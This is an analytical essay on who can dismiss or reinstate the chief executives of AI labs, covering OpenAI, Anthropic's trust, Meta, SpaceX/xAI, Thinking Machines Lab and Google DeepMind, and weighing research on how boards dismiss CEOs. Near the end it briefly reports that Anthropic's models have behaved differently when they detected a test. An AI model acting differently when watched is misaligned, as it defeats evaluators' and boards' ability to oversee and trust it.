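A group that chooses its own successors can also make bad decisions without any influence from management. A paper about OpenAI, covered by Fortune (2026), calls this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The paper warns that such guardians can harm investors and also defeat the purpose they were meant to protect. Anthropic's trustees could make that mistake by dismissing a chief executive who was running the company responsibly. The reported override offers some protection, but it would protect a bad chief executive just as well if the founders and employees supported him.

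Secrecy makes these risks hard to judge. In October 2026 loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement. The voting agreement might commit the trust to appointing directors in particular ways, in which case the trustees may be less free to replace the board than the certificate suggests. loops thought Anthropic might release both documents as part of the listing.

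Mowshowitz has a different objection, that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. People with this experience should be able to recognise a chief executive who misleads his board. They might find it harder to tell whether he had misdescribed the results of a safety test, and would probably need outside experts to help them judge.

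The trust has had little time to show how it would use its powers. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October, so half of the four trustees were new when the company went public. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, is one of the trustees who have left. In a statement that Anthropic published, he praised its leaders' commitment to safety. This suggests that the trustees and management were on good terms, but it is weak evidence of what the trustees would do in a serious dispute.

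The trustees do not appear to have removed a director or publicly opposed Amodei. They have used their power to appoint directors, most recently by choosing Narasimhan in April 2026. But when Anthropic filed its prospectus, they had left Kreps's seat empty for five months. Without that seat filled, their directors did not have enough votes to dismiss the chief executive if the other three directors opposed it.

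## Labs where the chief executive controls the vote or answers to a parent company

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds 60.8% of its stockholder votes. If the board dismissed him, he could replace the directors and take his job back. Elon Musk has stronger protection at SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, xAI. SpaceX's board cannot remove him unless the holders of a special class of shares agree, and he owns more than 90% of that class. The head of Google DeepMind has no comparable protection, because its parent company's management can probably replace them without a board vote.

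### How a controlling stockholder undoes a dismissal

Founders who want to sell most of a company and still control it usually create two classes of shares. The public buys shares with one vote each, and the founders keep shares with more votes, often ten each. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

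Suppose a Delaware company has 100 million shares. Of these, 80 million are Class A shares with one vote each, and 20 million are Class B shares with ten votes each, which makes 280 million votes in total. The chief executive owns 15 million Class B shares. She therefore has 150 million votes, or about 54%, although she owns only 15% of the shares. She also sits on the board with six outside directors, who want to dismiss her. Events could then go as follows:

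1. The six outside directors outvote her at a valid meeting and appoint a successor. She is no longer chief executive, but she is still a director and a stockholder.
2. As a stockholder, she signs a written consent that removes the six directors without cause and elects six people she trusts. She needs no other signature, because she holds a majority of all the votes.
3. The new board meets, dismisses the successor and reappoints her.

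All this could happen in a day, and the owners of the other 85% of the shares would hear about it afterwards. The new directors could not lawfully promise in advance to reinstate her, but a court probably would not interfere if they honestly thought she was the best person for the job.

A chief executive who controls the vote can replace the directors who fired her, but some companies' certificates slow this down. If the certificate rules out written consents, she needs a stockholder meeting, and her successor runs the company until it is held. If the directors have staggered terms, she may need to win seats at two annual meetings. The outside directors could also try to issue enough new shares to end her majority, but Delaware judges closely scrutinize any board action whose main purpose is to defeat a stockholder vote.

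A founder can control the vote with less than 15% of the shares. Suppose a company has 100 million Class A shares with one vote each and 10 million Class B shares with ten votes each, so that each class has 100 million votes. A founder who owned all of Class B and one Class A share would have a majority of the votes with about one-eleventh of the shares.

Directors have little reason to fire a chief executive who can use a controlling vote to dismiss them, unless they want to make a disagreement public. Listed companies in the United States must report the departure of a chief executive or a director within four business days. Investors, employees and regulators would therefore learn that a controlling chief executive had dismissed the whole board, which might deter some chief executives from doing it.

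### Meta

Zuckerberg is the founder, chief executive and chair of Meta, which develops AI models and runs Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he holds 99.8% of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. The share counts in the same document imply that he owns only about 13.5% of the company.

The board formally appears able to act against him. Eleven of the twelve people it nominated in 2026 were independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the independent directors meet without management at every regular board meeting. Under Delaware's default rules, they could discuss his dismissal in that session and vote on it when he rejoined the meeting. Hiding the plan from him to keep him from using his votes would carry some legal risk, as *Adlerstein* shows.

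Zuckerberg could remove Meta's directors by written consent, unless the company's certificate forbids it. Even if it does, he could replace the entire board at the next annual meeting, because every director serves a one-year term.

Meta's directors will switch to staggered three-year terms only when the Class B shares no longer carry a majority of the votes. This timing favours Zuckerberg, who can replace directors without delay while he controls the vote. Other stockholders will have to wait longer to replace directors who support him once he loses that control.

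Zuckerberg's duties to other stockholders would not prevent him from voting himself back in. In a warning to investors reprinted by TipRanks, Meta says he must act in good faith for stockholders as a director or officer, but may vote his shares in his own interests, even where those differ from other stockholders' interests. If he dies, the shares go to people or entities he has chosen, so someone else could inherit much of this power.

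Other stockholders cannot change Meta's two-class share structure without Zuckerberg's agreement. One of them proposed a change at the annual meeting in May 2026, and the board opposed it, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. Barchart reports that stockholders rejected the outside proposals. Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes and could have defeated any of these proposals by himself, so the result does not show what the other investors wanted. The board also opposed a proposal for Meta to publish voting results for each class of shares, which would have shown this.

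### SpaceX and xAI

xAI, which develops the Grok models, is no longer a separate company. It bought the owner of the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in turn on 2 February 2026. Whether Musk can lose control of xAI therefore depends on SpaceX, a Texas corporation that prepared to sell shares to the public in June 2026.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, under the company's charter, Elon Musk can be removed as chief executive, chair or director only with the approval of the holders of a majority of the Class B votes. Musk holds about 92% of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) concludes that no one else can remove him as long as he keeps a majority of that class.

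Meta's board could dismiss Zuckerberg, who would then have to win his job back. SpaceX's directors cannot remove Musk by their own vote, because the company's charter gives the final decision to a class of stockholders that he controls.

In the 3 June version of its prospectus, SpaceX expected Elon Musk to hold 82.4% of all votes after the offering, or 84.4% if he exercised certain share options. The final percentages may differ slightly, because the company filed the final version on 12 June, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026).

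Musk could lose his majority of all votes and still be impossible to remove. Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them, so each sale shrinks the class. According to the filing, Musk has about 5.2 billion Class B shares and everyone else has about 480 million. If the other holders kept theirs, he would have a majority of the class, and nobody could remove him, until his holding fell below about 480 million. If he kept his present Class A shares, he would by then own about a tenth of the company and have about a quarter of all votes. The company can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities, so a hostile board could not dilute his majority of the class by issuing them to anyone else.

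The Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. Musk can remove those directors by written consent, with or without cause and without notice. As long as he has a majority of all the votes, he can remove the other directors in the same way.

SpaceX's directors might try to put somebody else in charge of xAI while leaving Musk in his posts at SpaceX. According to the prospectus, the charter protects his positions as SpaceX's chief executive, chair and director. The prospectus does not mention any such protection for his post as chief technical officer or for the management of a subsidiary. But Musk could replace a majority of the directors at will, before or after such a vote.

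Stockholders who thought he had abused this power would find it hard to sue. Under the bylaws, a stockholder or group needs 3% of the shares to bring a derivative lawsuit, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf. At the expected offering price of $135 a share, 3% would cost about $53 billion. The claimant would also have to prove that a director or officer committed fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.

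Large investors objected before the sale. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which public pension officials complained that the structure broke the principle of "one share, one vote". The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) asked SpaceX to issue a single class of voting shares or at least set a date for the extra votes to end. The council recommends ending them within seven years unless each stockholder class votes to extend them. SpaceX's plan had no time limit, and Musk can pass Class B shares to relatives and certain trusts without converting them. The protection could therefore outlast his career, although the rule on removal names only him.

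### Thinking Machines Lab

A founder can also control the board directly, through extra votes as a director. Mira Murati, OpenAI's interim chief executive for two days in November 2023, reportedly obtained such votes at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she now runs. According to Palazzolo and Mascarenhas, in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, she was close to raising $2 billion from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, on terms that gave her one more vote than all the other directors combined.

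Under the reported formula, Murati would have five of nine votes on a board with four other directors. If investors added two more directors, she would have seven of thirteen, whereas a fixed five votes would no longer be a majority. She could defeat any motion to dismiss her and pass any motion that needed a simple majority.

If the company is incorporated in Delaware, the other directors probably could not even meet without her, because the quorum appears to depend on directors' votes rather than the number of directors. But stockholders with a majority of the votes could remove her as a director. She would then lose her extra board votes, and the remaining directors could dismiss her as chief executive. Her protection depends on who controls the stockholder vote as well as on the reported board terms.

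The evidence for those terms is thin. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported them in The Information while the deal was still open, and Fortune (2025) relied on their report, so it is not separate confirmation. Palazzolo later wrote, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, that Murati effectively had a full veto over decisions such as firing executives or accepting a takeover offer. Lawyers told Palazzolo that such control was unprecedented but might be becoming more common. This follow-up adds detail but comes from the same outlet. The company does not appear to have published its certificate, which would settle the matter. At least one figure later changed, from a $10 billion valuation in the original report to $12 billion by January 2026.

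Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that a group of important employees left Thinking Machines that month, several of them to return to OpenAI. Even if Murati has all the board votes that The Information described, she cannot use them to make researchers stay, just as OpenAI's directors could not with their legal control in 2023.

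### Google DeepMind and Alphabet

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. The parent company's management can normally dismiss the head of Google DeepMind, as it could any senior manager in a large company. Alphabet does not appear to have published any rule that would prevent this.

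Alphabet's stockholders would have no vote on dismissing the head of Google DeepMind, and its board would need to vote only if its own rules reserved the decision for the board. The head of Google DeepMind is not among the ten board candidates named in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), and so would have no right to notice of a board meeting or to vote at one.

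Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, who does not control the company's votes. Seven of the ten candidates for the board were independent. The other three were Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, so the independent candidates would have a majority even if all three voted against them.

Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, can decide every board seat if they vote together. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a stockholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, puts their combined share of the votes at 52%. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require directors to win a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. All directors stand for election each year, and stockholders can remove them with or without cause.

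If the independent directors dismissed Pichai against the founders' wishes, Page and Brin could elect a board that would bring him back. They could also replace directors who refused to dismiss him. But each founder would need the support of the other or of many other stockholders. If the founders disagreed, outside investors could decide the vote, which they cannot do at Meta or SpaceX.

### The labs compared

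The table assumes ordinary Delaware rules where a company has not published different ones, except for SpaceX, which is in Texas. The last column lists those who have the legal power to reinstate the chief executive, and excludes staff or business partners who could only press for it.

| Lab | Who can remove its chief executive | Vote needed | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group's board | Reportedly two-thirds of the nonemployee directors | The OpenAI Foundation, by replacing directors |
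| Anthropic | The board | Probably a majority of the directors present | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, by replacing its directors; reportedly also the founders and employees together |
| Meta | The board | A majority of the directors present | Zuckerberg, by replacing directors |
| xAI | Musk, as majority holder of SpaceX's Class B shares | A majority of the Class B votes to remove him from SpaceX's top posts | Musk, while he controls SpaceX's board elections |
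| Thinking Machines Lab | Reportedly nobody on the board without Murati's vote | A majority of the directors' votes, which she reportedly holds | Whoever controls the stockholder vote, by replacing directors |
| Google DeepMind | Google's management | None | Alphabet's board, or Page and Brin by replacing that board |

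## Should the chief executive of an AI lab be easy to dismiss?

Easy dismissal helps directors remove a chief executive who misleads them about dangerous technology, but it also makes them more likely to remove a good one by mistake. On balance, the evidence favours letting a simple majority of directors dismiss the chief executive without proving misconduct. Boards of ordinary companies seem to dismiss too rarely, and OpenAI's directors failed in 2023 mainly because they had prepared badly. Some lawyers and judges would still make dismissal slower or harder. Others think formal rules barely matter at companies that depend on scarce researchers and enormous investments.

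### The case for acting at once

Nobody seems to have published a full defence of dismissing an AI lab's chief executive quickly and without warning. OpenAI's former directors did act on the idea, and lawyers and judges have defended parts of it.

The argument for easy dismissal is that a chief executive who owns shares or has promised investors growth has a conflict of interest and may take risks that the public would refuse, so people with no stake in the profits need the power to step in. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, outside lawyers for Anthropic, presented the company's trust in this spirit, as an answer to how AI can develop safely.

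According to Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026), Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* in July 2026 that directors of a traditional corporation must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". That rule does not bind public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI Group, so their boards could justify removing a profitable chief executive for the public's sake more easily than Meta's could.

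Directors who answer to nobody may use their power badly. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call them "agents without principals". A company can reward directors for raising profits, but it can't measure benefits to humanity well enough to reward directors for them, and investors can't vote directors out for bad decisions.

Advocates of fast dismissal also assume that a chief executive who is warned will rally support or hide evidence. Ilya Sutskever feared this in 2023, as Allegro's directors had when they planned Eldon Klaassen's dismissal. The case for this assumption rests on individual disputes like these, and is stronger for hiding evidence than for rallying support. Sam Altman had almost no warning, yet most of the staff backed him within three days. Surprise protected the vote by OpenAI's directors, but also kept them from winning over the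 people whose support they would need afterwards.

The remaining premise is that waiting could be dangerous, because a lab might release a harmful system before a slower dismissal process ends. Tasha McCauley's testimony about the rising stakes for safety lends some support to this premise. But a board that fears a particular release can forbid it without dismissing anyone. Quick dismissal matters most when directors think the chief executive would evade such an order or hide the facts they need to give one.

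### The case for slowing boards down

People who want to make dismissal harder favour different remedies. OpenAI's bylaws reportedly require a supermajority. Leo Strine, as Delaware's chief justice, wanted every director to receive fair notice. WilmerHale noted that OpenAI's old board had acted without a full inquiry or a hearing for Altman. A founders' guide on JD Supra recommends a for-cause clause.

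Opponents of easy dismissal can point to the harm that a sudden removal does to people who had no part in the dispute. In 2023, the removal of OpenAI's chief executive threatened employees' savings, Microsoft's products and, if the staff had left, OpenAI's safety research. Requiring a two-thirds vote would not have prevented this danger, since the four directors who removed him already made up two-thirds of the board, but better preparation might have.

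A slower process should also produce a better decision, because directors would check their evidence and hear the chief executive's side. But extra time improves the evidence only if the chief executive can't use it to influence the witnesses, most of whom are their employees. An inquiry also can't always settle the matter, because directors have to judge for themselves whether they still trust the chief executive.

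The case for requiring a supermajority or cause to dismiss a chief executive holds only if boards would otherwise dismiss too readily. Research on ordinary companies mostly suggests that boards are too reluctant to dismiss.

### How often ordinary companies dismiss chief executives

Boards of Fortune 500 companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives a year, the finance professor Lucian Taylor said in The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011). He built a benchmark for judging whether 2% was too few because, he said, nobody had one.

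*Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) models directors who begin with a rough estimate of a new chief executive's ability and revise it as they watch the company's results. They replace the chief executive when they expect the gain to exceed the cost. Taylor estimated how large that cost must be to produce as few dismissals as companies actually make. He found that the average board behaves as if a replacement costs shareholders at least $200 million. He attributes most of this to entrenchment, meaning directors' own reluctance to act, and only a minor part to real costs such as severance pay. His model predicts that shareholder value would rise by 3% without the perceived cost, all else equal.

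Suppose directors think a new chief executive would add $150 million to a company's value, and the real cost of the change is $50 million. Shareholders would gain $100 million from a dismissal, but a board that acts as if the cost were $200 million would keep the current chief executive.

Taylor inferred the directors' reluctance from a model rather than observing it in boardrooms, so the division between real and perceived costs is uncertain. But even real costs can do a lot of damage. *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching* (Nickerson, 2013) estimates that switching chief executives costs the median company 20% of its annual earnings, and that this cost lowers the company's value by 4.8%. The reduction is about four times what a simpler method suggests, because that method misses companies that keep an unsuitable chief executive to avoid the cost of a change.

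The official dismissal rate also leaves out people who resign under pressure. Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, therefore estimated the share of all departures that would not have happened if the company had performed well, instead of sorting departures into forced and voluntary. Their estimate was 38% to 55%. As a hypothetical example, if 6% of chief executives left each year at companies that were doing well and 10% left across all companies, poor performance would account for four in every ten departures. Boards are thus less passive than the 2% figure implies, although Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards seem slow to learn how able a chief executive is.

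Boards also sometimes dismiss chief executives for the wrong reasons. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan studied 1,590 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2001. They compared companies in strong industries with companies in weak ones, where poor results were partly bad luck. When the industry's contribution to performance fell from the 75th to the 25th percentile, the chance of a forced departure rose by about half. This is the best evidence for a fuller inquiry, since it suggests that directors blame chief executives for events beyond their control.

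How much of this applies to AI labs is debatable. These researchers measured success by profits or share prices, whereas a lab's directors must also judge honesty and safety, which have no quarterly figures. These directors will probably take even longer than ordinary boards to assess a chief executive. Jenter and Kanaan's result suggests that good luck protects chief executives, so directors of a lab in a booming industry may be slow to act on doubts about the chief executive's candour.

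However, replacing a chief executive probably harms an AI lab more than it harms an ordinary company, because researchers can leave together and take their knowledge to a competitor. Taylor's conclusion that boards hesitate mostly because of directors' own reluctance may not hold for directors who are worried about such departures. His work is a good reason to be wary of rules that make dismissals even rarer, but it doesn't show whether a particular dismissal at OpenAI would be worthwhile.

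### Whoever holds the talent and the capital

A third position is that voting rules matter little, as Foley & Lardner implied in remarking that Altman had "the real power" in 2023. Several scholars whom Fried and Reiter cite hold versions of this view. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School wrote soon after the dismissal that "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Helen Toner and McCauley, who had tried and failed to remove Altman using the board's formal power, argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI firms mustn't govern themselves.

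One premise is that a lab's staff can veto any decision by threatening to leave. "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance", a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls employees with shares "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the mission. The threat of a mass departure worked at OpenAI in 2023, when another company had offered to hire the staff and the directors had not explained their decision in detail. Employees may accept a chief executive's dismissal if they receive a convincing explanation or have no employer they can move to together.

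The scholar Gad Weiss notes that investors who pay in stages can use the next payment to push a company away from safety. Their leverage depends on how soon the lab needs money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so its directors could resist pressure from investors for some time. They would find it harder to ignore suppliers, because the company has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash.

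Formal rules determine who has to persuade whom, so these premises don't justify supporters' conclusion that the rules only confirm what staff and funders would decide anyway. At SpaceX, Elon Musk can prevent his removal without persuading any employees. At OpenAI in 2023, Altman's supporters had to persuade the directors to rehire him, and he accepted conditions in return. Rules can also give votes to people who would otherwise have only informal influence, as Anthropic's apparently do for its employees.

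Nobody has yet seen how a listed lab behaves when its mission and its profits clearly conflict. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expects "the real test" to come when the public benefit becomes costly (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

### Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI

Most critics of mission-driven boards fear that they will do too little, but Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that such boards may also do too much. They compare the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit with the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought Ben & Jerry's. Nine of that board's eleven members chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

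For two decades Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their conflicts in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence, because they objected to sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value. A year later Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories.

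Fried and Reiter call this result "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman kept his job, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring preserved the risk, since the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors. They do not expect a repeat soon, partly because competitors have caught up and engineers could take any abandoned project elsewhere. But they think the risk will grow as new directors arrive.

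The evidence of harm is weaker than this account implies. Unilever released disappointing financial results at about the same time, and a Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite links its chief executive's departure to a "GSK debacle" and an activist investor. They count Mira Murati among the safety-minded people whose exit may have made OpenAI less safe, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay. WilmerHale found that worries about product safety did not cause his dismissal. If so, it is less clear that the directors defeated their own purpose. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that motives are hard to know and that they have only two failures to study. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

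The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's never had the power to dismiss its chief executive. Unilever appointed the chief executive and later dismissed one after a fight over the brand's politics, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The dispute is useful evidence about directors whom investors can't remove, but weak evidence of how such directors would use a power to dismiss.

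*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), written before Fried and Reiter's paper, gives a rival explanation of what went wrong. It blames the "unchecked parent corporation" and argues that such a subsidiary needs more legal protection. Later events give this explanation some support. Unilever separated its ice cream business in 2025, and the new parent company imposed term limits that disqualified the chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court, but for now the owner has succeeded in removing directors who were supposed to be protected from removal.

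Fried and Reiter prefer a remedy they call a "kill switch", which would let a large majority of stockholders end the guardians' power. They said Anthropic had one, based on the terms before its listing. Fried told Gioino that guardians who knew investors could remove them would back off before going too far. But the override that Mowshowitz found in the October 2026 prospectus belongs to the founders and employees, the groups most likely to side with a popular chief executive. If outside investors no longer have a similar power, the switch protects management more than those investors.

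OpenAI Group's charter contains a milder check. Fried and Reiter report that holders of two-thirds of the voting power outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. On a board of nine, that is three directors, the same number of allies Altman needs to keep his job. But the Foundation would choose the replacements, so Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use this power.

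### What each safeguard prevents and what it costs

Safeguards that prepare directors before a dispute generally have fewer drawbacks than rules that restrict their vote once they have lost confidence in the chief executive.

If directors present their concerns to the chief executive and listen to the answers before voting on dismissal, they can catch mistakes such as the unchecked claims in Sutskever's memo, but they lose secrecy, which a narrow majority may need. They can keep most of the benefit of a hearing by suspending the chief executive first, as a committee of Market Basket's board did with Arthur T. Demoulas, and holding the hearing before they decide on dismissal. A suspended chief executive can still phone the staff but no longer controls the records or the witnesses' careers.

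Requiring a supermajority to dismiss a chief executive prevents a small faction from acting alone, but it lets an even smaller one protect a bad chief executive. For example, a board might have eight directors who judge the case independently and a chief executive who always votes against dismissal. Suppose each director has a 70% chance of supporting a justified dismissal and a 30% chance of supporting a wrongful one. Raising the requirement from five votes to six then cuts the chance that a wrongful dismissal passes from about 6% to 1%, but it also cuts the chance that a justified one passes from 81% to 55%. These figures are only illustrative, because real directors influence one another. If boards already dismiss too seldom, though, losing justified dismissals is a serious drawback.

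Anthropic may have had a similar rule before its listing. Fried and Reiter found that some of its board decisions could require the support of either an investor-elected director or 61% of the directors, meaning five of the seven. The agreement that listed those decisions was not public. If dismissing the chief executive was among them, the trust's four directors could not have done it alone.

If directors could remove a chief executive only for cause, they could not do so over a personal quarrel or a disagreement about strategy. They would also have to keep a chief executive whom they no longer believed but could not prove to be dishonest. If they dismissed the chief executive anyway, the two sides might spend months in court over who was in charge. Requiring directors to give staff and major partners written reasons would be a better compromise. OpenAI's directors would then have had to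 decide in advance which examples they could reveal without exposing Murati as a source.

Requiring an independent inquiry before dismissal guards against relying on secondhand evidence and against blaming a chief executive for bad luck. WilmerHale's inquiry took about three months, which is a long time to leave someone in charge of the people investigators want to interview. Outside lawyers could instead do a shorter review, report to a committee that excludes the chief executive, and finish after the board suspends them. Directors who fear imminent and serious harm should be free to act before the review ends.

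**A board can agree on a successor in advance.** Every board needs a plan in case its chief executive falls ill or dies, so keeping one up to date doesn't reveal that directors are considering a dismissal. Allegro's directors had settled on Raymond Hood before they dismissed Klaassen, and the dismissal stood. OpenAI's directors had not made sure of Murati's support in the same way. The main drawback is that word may leak when directors ask a candidate whether they would take over after a dismissal. Choosing a fellow director, as Allegro did, reduces that risk, but employees may not follow someone they barely know.

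Direct access to staff and records is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it helps directors reach the right decision, whether that is to dismiss the chief executive or keep them. Gadinis points out that insiders at Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX knew of trouble well before outsiders did. Directors who regularly speak to employees and read internal records can check what the chief executive tells them without revealing any plan to dismiss, and they need not rely on one executive's screenshots. However, managers may resent this access, and confidential information may leak.

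At an AI lab, even insiders may not know enough about how the models behave and are used. Gadinis notes that Anthropic has warned that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every use of them. Directors therefore also need technical experts. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept evaluators embedded in the company. They would help the board most if they reported to it directly.

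Directors appointed from outside, who do not owe their seats to the chief executive, should feel less of the reluctance that Taylor described. They may also know less about AI, and if nobody can remove them, they create the risk that Fried and Reiter describe. Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir, whom Fried and Reiter cite, worry instead that public-interest directors without stockholders' backing will have "largely symbolic" influence. A board could reduce both problems by including a minority of directors elected by investors or employees. These directors could warn the others before a vote how those groups would react to a dismissal, although each of them might also warn the chief executive.
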